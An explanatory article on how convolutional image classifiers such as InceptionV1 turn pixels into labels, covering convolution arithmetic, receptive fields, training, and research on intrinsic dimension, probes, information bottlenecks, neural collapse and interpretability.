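# How image classifiers turn pixels into labels, and why people find the process hard to read

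## What an image classifier computes, layer by layer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "teapot". The best ones are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplication and addition whose constants, called weights, are learned from example pictures. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) points out that no programmer wrote down what defines a cat. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and intermediate result, but it is often unclear what those numbers represent, and researchers disagree about why.

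Much of the work on that problem concerns convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The usual example is InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it won that year's ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The competition version has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million pictures for training and 50,000 for validation. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over many crops of each picture, and its top five guesses omitted the right label 6.67% of the time. A single network using one crop had an error rate of 10.07% on the same measure.

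### The picture as an array

A digital picture is an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the usual convention, in which the array is ordered by height, then width, then color channel (red, green, blue), starting from the top-left corner, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. InceptionV1 takes a picture of 224×224 pixels, so its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A preliminary step subtracts the average color from these numbers. The array does not mark which objects are in the picture or where they are.

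### One filter by hand

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation.

Take a grayscale patch with a bright bar on a dark background, and a 3×3 filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right:

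```
Patch (6×6)              Filter (3×3)
10 10 10 10 10 10        -1  0  1
10 10 10 10 10 10        -1  0  1
10 10 90 90 90 10        -1  0  1
10 10 90 90 90 10
10 10 90 90 90 10        Bias: -100
10 10 90 90 90 10

Sums plus bias           After ReLU           After 2×2 max pooling
 -20  -20 -100 -180        0   0   0   0       60   0
  60   60 -100 -260       60  60   0   0      140   0
 140  140 -100 -340      140 140   0   0
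 140  140 -100 -340      140 140   0   0
```

When the filter covers the left end of rows three to five, the pixels in each row are 10, 10, 90, so each row contributes −10 + 0 + 90 = 80. The three rows add up to 240, and the bias of −100 lowers the total to 140. At the right end of the same rows, the pixels are 90, 90, 10, so each row contributes −80 and the total after the bias is −340. The filter gives a high number where dark turns to bright from left to right, and a low number where bright turns to dark.

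Next, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. In the example, ReLU also removes the filter's negative response to the bar's right-hand edge, so the network needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect that edge.

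Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block. If the bar moves one pixel to the left, the pooled grid stays exactly the same, with 60 and 140 on the left and zeros on the right. If it moves one pixel to the right instead, the grid changes because the edge now straddles two blocks. Pooling therefore makes the output less sensitive to some small shifts but not others, and it discards the edge's exact location.

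A real filter covers all the channels of its input at once. For filter *k* with stride *s* (how many positions it moves at a time), the number at row *i* and column *j* of the output is

```
a_k(i, j) = max( 0,  b_k + Σ w_k(u, v, c) · x(s·i + u, s·j + v, c) )
```

where the sum runs over the filter's rows *u*, columns *v* and input channels *c*. That output number is an *activation*. The full grid of activations from one filter is its *feature map*, and the filter together with its outputs is a *channel* or *neuron*, two words for the same thing. Confusingly, the red, green and blue planes of the input are also "channels". After the first layer the word has nothing to do with color.

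### InceptionV1 from end to end

The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 filters, each 7×7×3, which move across the picture two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). For an input of width *n*, a filter of width *k*, a stride of *s* and a border of zeros *p* pixels wide (the padding), the output width is (n + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down. With n = 224, k = 7, s = 2 and p = 3, that gives 112. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech apply the same formula to an older network, AlexNet, whose 11×11 filters at stride 4 turn a 227-pixel picture into a 55×55 grid.

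The table below shows the rest of the network, using the shapes that Szegedy and colleagues list. The last column gives the width in pixels of the image area that can affect one activation.

| Stage | Output shape | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224×224×3 | 1 |
| First convolution, 7×7 | 112×112×64 | 7 |
| Second convolution, 3×3 | 56×56×192 | 19 |
| Module 3b | 28×28×480 | 91 |
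| Module 4e | 14×14×832 | 427 |
| Module 5b | 7×7×1,024 | 715 |
| Global average pooling | 1,024 | whole picture |
| Last linear layer | 1,000 | whole picture |

Between stages, max pooling with stride 2 halves the height and width. The number of channels increases, so later stages have fewer positions and more measurements at each.

From the third stage on, the layers are grouped into nine "Inception modules", which give the network its name. Two work at 28×28, five at 14×14 and two at 7×7. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* describes four parallel branches in each module. Three have 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters respectively, and the fourth takes a 3×3 maximum followed by 1×1 filters. All four produce grids of the same height and width, and the module stacks their channels. In module 3b the branches produce 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, which add up to the 480 in the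 table.

A 1×1 filter covers a single position, and its output is a weighted sum of all the channels there. The designers put these filters before larger ones to reduce the amount of arithmetic. For example, the 5×5 branch of module 3b receives 256 channels. Applying ninety-six 5×5 filters directly to them would require 614,400 weights. Using 1×1 filters to reduce the 256 channels to 32 first brings the branch's total to 84,992, about a seventh as many.

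InceptionV1 also normalizes its activations at two points near the start, dividing each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighboring channels at the same position. Later networks mostly use batch normalization instead. For each channel, it subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by one learned constant and adds another. After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed, so batch normalization amounts to one multiplication and one addition per activation.

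### How the receptive field widens

The *receptive field* of an activation is the part of the picture that can affect it. (Szegedy and colleagues use the same words for the size of the whole input, which is a different thing.) Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for its width:

```
r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)
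```

In InceptionV1, each output of the first convolution depends on a patch of the image 7 pixels wide. The pooling layer after it is 3 wide, and its inputs are 2 pixels apart, so it widens the patch by 2 × 2 = 4 pixels. The second convolution is also 3 wide, but its inputs are 4 pixels apart, so it adds 8, for a total of 19. By the last modules, neighboring positions are 32 pixels apart, and each 5×5 filter adds 128 pixels. The final patch is 715 pixels wide, more than three times the width of the picture, so each of the 49 positions in the 7×7 grid can depend on every pixel.

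These are the widest paths. Receptive fields can differ a good deal between channels in the same layer. In module 3a, they are 27 pixels wide for channels from the 1×1 branch and 59 pixels wide for channels from the 5×5 branch.

The formula also gives only the pixels that can affect an activation, not how much each one does. Pixels near the center of the field affect the activation through many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the actual influence and found a bell-shaped curve that occupies only a fraction of the theoretical area. So a late activation in InceptionV1 still corresponds to a rough location in the image, even though every pixel can affect it.

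### From features to a label

Module 5b outputs 1,024 feature maps, each a 7×7 grid of numbers. Global average pooling replaces each map with the average of its 49 numbers. The resulting list of 1,024 numbers, called the *final features*, is the only input to the rest of the network.

The last linear layer computes one score per class, the *logit*. For class *c* it multiplies each final feature by a weight that belongs to that feature and that class, adds up the 1,024 products and adds a bias:

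```
z_c = b_c + w_c,1 · f_1 + w_c,2 · f_2 + … + w_c,1024 · f_1024
```

There is no ReLU afterwards, so a logit can be negative. These weights are harder to interpret than they look, and the meaning of each one depends on what the feature it multiplies represents.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

```
p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)
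```

If there were only three classes, with logits of 5 for tabby cat, 3 for lynx and 0 for teapot, the exponentials would be 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and the probabilities would be 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A difference of 2 between two classes always gives odds of about 7.4 to 1.

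The rows of the table in Szegedy and colleagues' paper add up to about 6.8 million parameters (weights and biases) and 1.5 billion multiplications for one picture. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, gives 7 million and 1.53 billion. The paper's table has some errors. For the first convolution, it lists 2,700 parameters and 34 million multiplications, but the layer has 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights and applies them at 12,544 positions, which makes 118 million multiplications. Multiplying out all the filter sizes gives 6.99 million weights, so the survey's 7 million is the more accurate round figure.

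Modules 5a and 5b and the last linear layer hold about half of all the weights but account for less than a tenth of the multiplications, because the modules apply each filter at only 49 positions and the linear layer is applied only once. The second convolution has under 2% of the weights but accounts for nearly a quarter of the multiplications.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights. The network processes a batch of labeled pictures, and the loss for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the picture in the three-class example was really a lynx, the loss is −ln(0.119), or about 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus one for the correct class. In this example, the slopes are +0.88 for tabby cat, −0.88 for lynx and +0.006 for teapot. Backpropagation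 then uses the chain rule to work back through the layers and compute the slope for every weight, and each weight is moved a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This process is repeated many times over the full set of about 1.2 million pictures.

Szegedy and colleagues worried that gradients would shrink as they passed back through so many layers, so during training they attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network and added each one's loss to the total with a weight of 0.3. They removed these classifiers after training. They also used dropout to guard against overfitting, switching off a random 40% of the final features at each training step.

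Training uses only pictures, labels and the network's own probabilities. The loss has no term for whether a channel corresponds to an ear or to anything else with a name. Two sets of filters that yield the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one finds whiskers and the other finds a statistic of fur texture that has no name. Nameable features may still appear, because they are useful or because the network's design favors them. Nobody specifies these features in advance, so finding one is a discovery about the trained network.

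### The wider family

In 2012, AlexNet became the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet challenge, which started computer vision's switch to neural networks. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million parameters. InceptionV1 had 22 layers and about a ninth as many parameters.

ResNet won the 2015 ImageNet competition with 152 layers. Its novelty was the *residual connection*, a path that adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x) and F only has to supply a correction. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives the standard reason for this design, which is that it provides a direct path back through the network for gradients that would otherwise vanish over many layers. Residual connections also make the network harder to read, because a channel after such a block holds a running total of contributions from several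 earlier blocks. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so it is a little simpler to read in this respect.

Vision transformers (2020) drop the sliding filter. The version that *Open Horizons* (2025) uses cuts the picture into patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly mixes the lists by self-attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the picture. Any patch can therefore affect any other from the first layer on. ConvNeXt (2022) went back to convolution but borrowed larger filters and an updated block design from transformers.

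Transformers displaced convolutional networks from the top of the rankings, but their lead is small among models of similar size. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) credits large filters and better training recipes with helping convolutional networks recover much of the difference. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, compare models of similar size on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels. In the group with mostly 85 to 100 million parameters, the best convolutional network classifies 84.9% of pictures correctly, the best vision transformer 85.5%, and their own newer design 85.6%. These figures are not overall accuracy records.

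On cheap hardware, however, convolutional networks are ahead of transformers. Light convolutional networks dominate low-power microcontrollers, according to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026), and older accelerator chips run short of memory on transformers or lack the operations for them. New convolutional models also keep appearing. *PyTorch Image Models* (timm), a widely used code library, added another family with ImageNet weights in October 2026. Because convolutional classifiers are still in use, how to read them remains a practical question.

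### Access and legibility

Anyone with the weights and a picture can inspect every step so far. Given enough time, they could redo all 1.5 billion multiplications on paper and get the same label.

A part of the network is *legible* if someone can describe it well enough for a person to predict when it responds and what changes if it is altered. The 3×3 filter above is easy to describe this way. It responds to a left-to-right step from dark to bright, and flipping the signs of its weights would make it respond to the opposite step. Real first layers are nearly as easy to describe, because their weights apply directly to colors. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that the first layers of convolutional networks reliably contain detectors for stripes or edges at a particular angle, and for contrasts between colors.

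In higher layers, the weights apply to channels from earlier layers instead of colors. A 1×1 filter in module 4a has 480 weights, one for each channel of module 3b. We can see every weight, but knowing that channel 17 has a weight of 0.3 and channel 212 has a weight of −0.1 isn't enough to describe what the filter responds to. We also need to know what those channels respond to, which depends on channels in even earlier layers.

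In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether a reader who has all of a network's weights can tell what the network does. Ahmed trained small convolutional classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, and gave every weight as plain text to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model had to work out what the networks classified without using tools or running them.

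The model correctly calculated from the normalization constants that one network had stopped after about three training steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it also found a pattern of signs in the last layer that separates the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs.

The model did poorly at identifying what the outputs meant. Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network to move the vehicle classes to other positions. The model still found the split between vehicles and animals, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order and got every pair of classes that it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. It labeled one of that network's outputs "frog", although a feature that favors that output activates most on trees. When Ahmed scrambled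 a network's weights, reducing its accuracy to chance, the model's best guess for the dataset was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

These were mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed calls them exploratory. In the earlier report by Takehi and colleagues to which Ahmed was responding, GPT-6 Astra correctly named the game that a small network had learned to play, but the prompt included part of the meaning by describing what each input channel represented. Ahmed's test also didn't allow running the classifier on pictures and observing the results, which is the most useful way to investigate one. Even so, it is a clear example of a reader who had all the numbers and calculated correctly with them but did not know what they represented.

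People who try to make a network legible often ask different questions about its parts. Some ask which pictures, and which regions of them, raise a channel's activation. Others ask what the channel causes, which they have to test by intervening, for example by setting the channel to zero and watching the logits. A channel may respond reliably to floppy ears yet hardly change the score of any dog label, if its outgoing weights are small or other channels cancel its effect.

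An explanation of a network can also be incomplete. Someone might correctly describe fifty of the 1,024 final features but have no description of the other 974. Or their description of a channel might fit the twenty pictures that activate it most strongly but not the thousands that activate it weakly, even though weak activations enter the next weighted sum in the same way as strong ones.

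## How representations grow and shrink between input and output

A layer's *representation* of a picture is the full list of activations the layer produces for it. People often say that a classifier compresses a picture on its way through the layers. This could mean that later layers have fewer activations, that the activations have fewer independent ways to vary, or that they carry less information about the picture. These three quantities don't rise and fall together.

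Suppose we photograph a teapot on a turntable from every angle without moving the camera or the lights. Each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, but the angle alone is enough to identify it. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate its members, so this set has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Writing down every pixel twice would double the count of numbers without changing the intrinsic dimension or the information, while giving every pixel the photograph's average color would erase the teapot without changing the count.

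### Counting activations

The count is easy to get by multiplying out the layer shapes that Szegedy and colleagues list for InceptionV1.

| Stage | Activations | Relative to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 150,528 | 1.00 |
| First convolution | 802,816 | 5.33 |
| Max pooling | 200,704 | 1.33 |
| Second convolution | 602,112 | 4.00 |
| Max pooling | 150,528 | 1.00 |
| Module 3b | 376,320 | 2.50 |
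| Max pooling | 94,080 | 0.63 |
| Module 4e | 163,072 | 1.08 |
| Max pooling | 40,768 | 0.27 |
| Module 5b | 50,176 | 0.33 |
| Global average pooling | 1,024 | 0.007 |

The first convolution outputs more than five times as many numbers as the picture contains, because its output has a quarter as many positions but 64 activations at each one instead of three color values. After that, each max pooling step divides the count by four, and the convolutions that follow add channels, which multiplies it by 3, 2.5, 1.7 and 1.2 in turn. None of these factors reaches four, so each peak is lower than the one before. The largest proportional drop is at the end, when global average pooling is applied.

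The designers fixed these counts before training, so the counts are the same whether the network is trained or random, and whether the input is a photograph of a cat or a blank square. They measure how much room a layer has, but not how much of it the pictures occupy or how many features the layer represents, which may be more than its number of neurons.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension depends on the trained weights and the pictures, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample. They run many pictures through the network and treat each picture's activations at a given layer as a point in a space with one axis per activation. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbor (r1) and its second nearest (r2).

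TwoNN relies on the fact that volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. In *d* dimensions, a ball with half the radius has (1/2)^d of the volume. If points are spread evenly in the neighborhood, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. The chance that the second neighbor is more than *x* times as far away as the first is therefore x^(−d), and fitting this curve to the ratios from N points gives *d*:

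```
μ = r2 / r1
P(μ > x) = x^(−d)
d ≈ N / (ln μ_1 + ln μ_2 + … + ln μ_N)
```

On a line, the median ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor to its distance to its nearest is 2. The median falls to 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.007 in a hundred. A high dimension estimate therefore means that most points have two nearest neighbors at almost the same distance. The method tends to underestimate high dimensions, and Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

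"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" (2019) reports tests on 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks (plain stacks of 3×3 convolutions) and five ResNets. The researchers ran 500 pictures from each of the seven largest classes through each network. At each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class, roughly the number of variables needed to describe its representations, and averaged the seven estimates. The average rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network.

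The number of activations alone doesn't explain this hump. In VGG-16, the estimated dimension kept rising after the number of activations had begun to fall. When the same network had random weights, the estimated dimension stayed nearly flat across the layers, so the hump comes from training.

The dimension estimates for the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, used about 2,000 training pictures from all the classes. They ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 activations. Networks with lower estimates classified test pictures more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. The correlation doesn't show that lowering a network's dimension would make it more accurate, because the 14 networks come from only three families and the more accurate ones also differ in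 depth and design.

Ansuini and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the straight *directions* (fixed weighted combinations of a layer's neurons) along which the activations vary most. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 directions were needed to cover 90% of the variance, but the TwoNN estimate was about 18. They concluded that the representations lie on a curved surface. For example, one coordinate is enough to specify a position on a circle, but drawing the circle takes two straight axes. If they are right, a representation with few independent coordinates may still need many fixed directions to describe it.

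### Whether the dimension really rises

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the early rise cannot be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. Their proof uses Lipschitz maps, which are functions that never stretch the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a sheet into a line, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. Convolution, ReLU, pooling and batch normalization are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them, so the true dimension can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next but never rise.

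The theorem implies that a curve that rises has the wrong shape, so the estimators' error can't be similar in every layer. People who use these estimators already knew that they underestimate in high dimensions, but hoped that the error was similar enough across layers to preserve the curve's shape. Estimating each class separately doesn't solve the problem, since the estimates for single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34 also rise.

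The estimates may rise partly because they start too low. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if you stretch a set of points far enough along one coordinate, its measured dimension drops to one, whatever its true dimension is. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, which could have this effect. Ansuini and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, by adding a random amount of brightness to each whole picture. The estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A small network showed no early rise when trained on the original digits, but it did when trained on the altered ones, and it still classified about 98% of those correctly. The early layers seem to reduce the influence of brightness, so other differences between pictures contribute more to the distances between them.

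Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. They measured this spread with an entropy formula and found that it rises and falls much as the estimates do in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. But one of Ansuini and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this explanation. In VGG-16, the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance had much the same profile in trained and untrained networks, whereas the TwoNN profile changed greatly with training. The results may differ because the two groups measured spread differently.

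The theorem allows the true dimension to fall in late layers but doesn't prove that this happens. The 2019 measurements still show a consistent pattern across networks, but we shouldn't read the peak of 100 to 120 as a count of the independent properties that a middle layer represents.

### Linear probes

For a classifier, the number of coordinates in a representation matters less than whether a weighted sum of them can separate the classes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how well a weighted sum does this at each layer of trained networks. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a *linear probe*, which has the same form as the network's last layer, on the activations of each layer.

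In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw picture misclassified 99% of ImageNet validation pictures. The error was 94% after the first residual block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at almost every block, even though training rewards separable classes only at the network's output. The error also fell smoothly in Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1.

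To keep the ResNet probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all its positions. The first block's probe therefore received 256 numbers and the last block's received 2,048, which gave later probes an advantage. But the probes' error fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of inputs can't explain the whole trend.

Alain and Bengio explain these results by arguing that information about the label becomes easier to use as it passes through the layers. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that if each layer is computed only from the one before, no layer can contain more information about the label than the picture did. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw codes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could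 quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

A probe shows what a weighted sum could extract from a layer, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses. Even layers with random weights can lower a probe's error. On MNIST, the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network, with most of the drop at the first ReLU.

### Rebuilding the picture from a layer

A network can make classes easier to separate while keeping other information about the image. To see what it keeps, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover pictures from the activations of a close copy of AlexNet. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to bring the activations at a chosen layer closer to those of the original picture. They also penalized extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between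 neighboring pixels, both of which are rare in photographs.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph, though they became blurrier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers near the end contained similar parts in a different arrangement. A picture of a flamingo, reconstructed from the deepest layers, showed several flamingos or pieces of flamingo in various places and sizes. Even reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores contained some recognizable elements.

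The paper's error figures compare the activations of the reconstruction with those of the original, not their pixels. The average error for the last layer was only 8.5%, less than for most earlier layers at the settings the researchers preferred. A low error for a reconstruction that looks little like the original means that many different pictures have nearly the same activations. With a weaker penalty on unnatural pixels, the activations matched even more closely, but the results barely resembled photographs.

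In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the reconstruction. It recovered colors and rough outlines from the higher layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. Part of the reconstruction can come from what the second network learned about pictures in general. For example, if "flamingo" has a high probability, pink is a good guess. Still, both studies found that late layers contain more information about the picture than just its label, although much of the detail is gone.

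### The information bottleneck dispute

Some researchers have argued that these networks work because they lose information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied this idea in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) using mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In an ideal "information bottleneck", a layer would keep only the bits that help predict the label.

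Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to sort 4,096 possible inputs, each with 12 dimensions, into two classes. Its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and its nonlinear step was tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To compute the mutual information, they divided that range into 30 bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. During a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked this compression to the network's success on new examples and attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches.

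In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. It was also absent from the ReLU layers of larger networks trained on MNIST.

They explained the difference between tanh and ReLU with a single neuron. As its incoming weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every output toward −1 or 1, so almost all the outputs land in the two end bins. Knowing the bin then gives about one bit of information, roughly as much as the result of a coin toss. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows. The bins are part of the measurement, not the network. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and an activation computed exactly from it is generally infinite.

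Saxe and colleagues found little support for the other claims either. Some networks without a compression phase did well on new examples, and some with one did not. The tanh network compressed about as much when they trained it on all the examples at once, without the randomness of small batches. They also gave a network some inputs that were irrelevant to the task. Its hidden layers lost information about those inputs while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

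InceptionV1 uses ReLU throughout, so the 2017 result gives no reason to expect a compression phase in its training. ReLU and max pooling do discard information, but that loss comes from the network's design and occurs even with random weights.

### A classifier that discards nothing until the end

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed directly that a good classifier doesn't need to lose information as it goes. They built a network from steps that can be undone exactly. Each step splits the activations into two halves, *x* and *y*, and computes

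```
new x = y
new y = x + F(y)
```

where *F* is a small stack of convolutions, batch normalization and ReLU. Suppose x = 3, y = 5 and F squares its input. The new pair is 5 and 3 + 25 = 28. To go back, we take the 5, square it and subtract 25 from 28, which gives 3 again. *F* itself can be impossible to invert, because the step always keeps the number that went into it. In place of pooling, the network moves neighboring positions into separate channels, which shrinks the grid without dropping any numbers.

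One version has 300 layers and holds 150,528 activations at every depth until the final stage, which averages over positions, applies ReLU and computes the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet validation pictures by running this version backwards from its last convolutional layer, with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the computer's rounding error. It misclassified 26.7% of pictures, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet of similar size. Another version matched the ResNet's error rate but had 181 million parameters, compared with the ResNet's 26 million.

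The classes still became easier to separate with depth. For 100 ImageNet classes, Jacobsen and colleagues averaged each block's activations over positions and applied two simple classifiers, a linear one and one that gave each picture the label of its nearest neighbor. Both improved steadily through the network. At the final layer, about 200 principal components were enough to classify nearly as well as with all of them.

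The true intrinsic dimension can't change in this part of the network either. Schulte and Rügamer note that it stays constant when both a map and its inverse are Lipschitz, as they are here. The network classifies well even though the activation count, the true dimension and the information about the picture all stay fixed until the last stage. The activations are rearranged so that differences between classes come to dominate, while the remaining detail survives in variations too small to affect distances much.

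This network is purpose-built, and ordinary ones do discard information. But it shows that we can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its late layers have discarded the background, lighting or pose.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last hidden layer when training continues after the network classifies virtually every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall at that point, because the network can keep raising the probability of the correct label. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks (in a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones) on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and observed four changes that they call *neural collapse*:

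1. The final features of all training pictures in a class move toward the average for that class.
2. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
3. Each class's weights in the last linear layer line up with the average features of that class.
4. The network's decision approaches a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

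The angles follow from the symmetry. Take *C* vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine *a*. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a. This must equal zero, so

```
a = −1 / (C − 1)
```

Two classes point in opposite directions. Three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/999, so they are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. For *C* classes, the arrangement spans *C* − 1 dimensions, which is 999 for ImageNet and would just fit into InceptionV1's 1,024 final features.

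If collapse were complete, the final features of a training picture would reveal its class but no other details, such as fur or whiskers. All the training pictures would fall on 1,000 separate points, one for each class, and the point for "tabby cat" would be no closer to "lynx" than to "teapot".

Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and that signs of it appear before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to show that collapse can fail to occur on test pictures. In several of that paper's settings, more collapse on the training set coincided with worse results on test pictures or on a new task.

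Papyan and colleagues describe the extra training as beneficial. Test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median change over all 21 was a gain of only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where ResNet's accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet's from 65.04% to 62.38%.

Their training also favored collapse. They removed dropout and didn't use data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures), and their ImageNet networks saw only 600 pictures per class, about half the full set. InceptionV1's designers used dropout and the full set, so we shouldn't assume that its final features are close to collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as an empirical phenomenon, and lists network size, training loss and optimization method among the conditions researchers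 have studied to explain it.

### The tunnel in late layers

Neural collapse concerns the last hidden layer, but something similar can begin much earlier. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached linear probes to every layer of networks trained on small images. They found that most of the separation between classes happened in the early layers, and that the later layers, which they call the *tunnel*, added little accuracy.

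The tunnel is defined to start at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7. In a 34-layer ResNet, it was layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Inside the VGG network's tunnel, representations of pictures from the same class moved closer together, and the classes moved further apart. The number of directions in which the representations varied appreciably fell to about the number of classes.

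The tunnel layers still contribute to the network's performance. Their weights change little during training, but performance dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset those weights to their starting values.

The tunnel also makes the representation less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell across the tunnel's layers, along with the number of directions in use, because the properties that distinguish the new classes had become harder for a weighted sum to pick out.

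All these networks had far more capacity than their tasks required, and none had more than 100 classes. Alain and Bengio tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The probe on its second-to-last block was right 61% of the time and the probe on the last block 69%. The second-to-last block therefore reached only 88% of the last one's accuracy, so by the 95% rule the network has almost no tunnel. InceptionV1 also has 1,000 classes to separate and is much smaller than ResNet-50, so it probably doesn't have a long tunnel either.

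### Same pictures, different labels

The representations in late layers depend on the training labels as well as the images. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with the correct labels, then trained the same network again with the labels randomly shuffled. It memorized the shuffled training set without error. The estimated dimension fell toward the output with the correct labels, but grew considerably in the second half of the network with the shuffled ones. Masarczyk and colleagues made a less drastic change, training on subsets of the CIFAR-100 classes, and found that the tunnel began earlier when there were fewer classes to separate.

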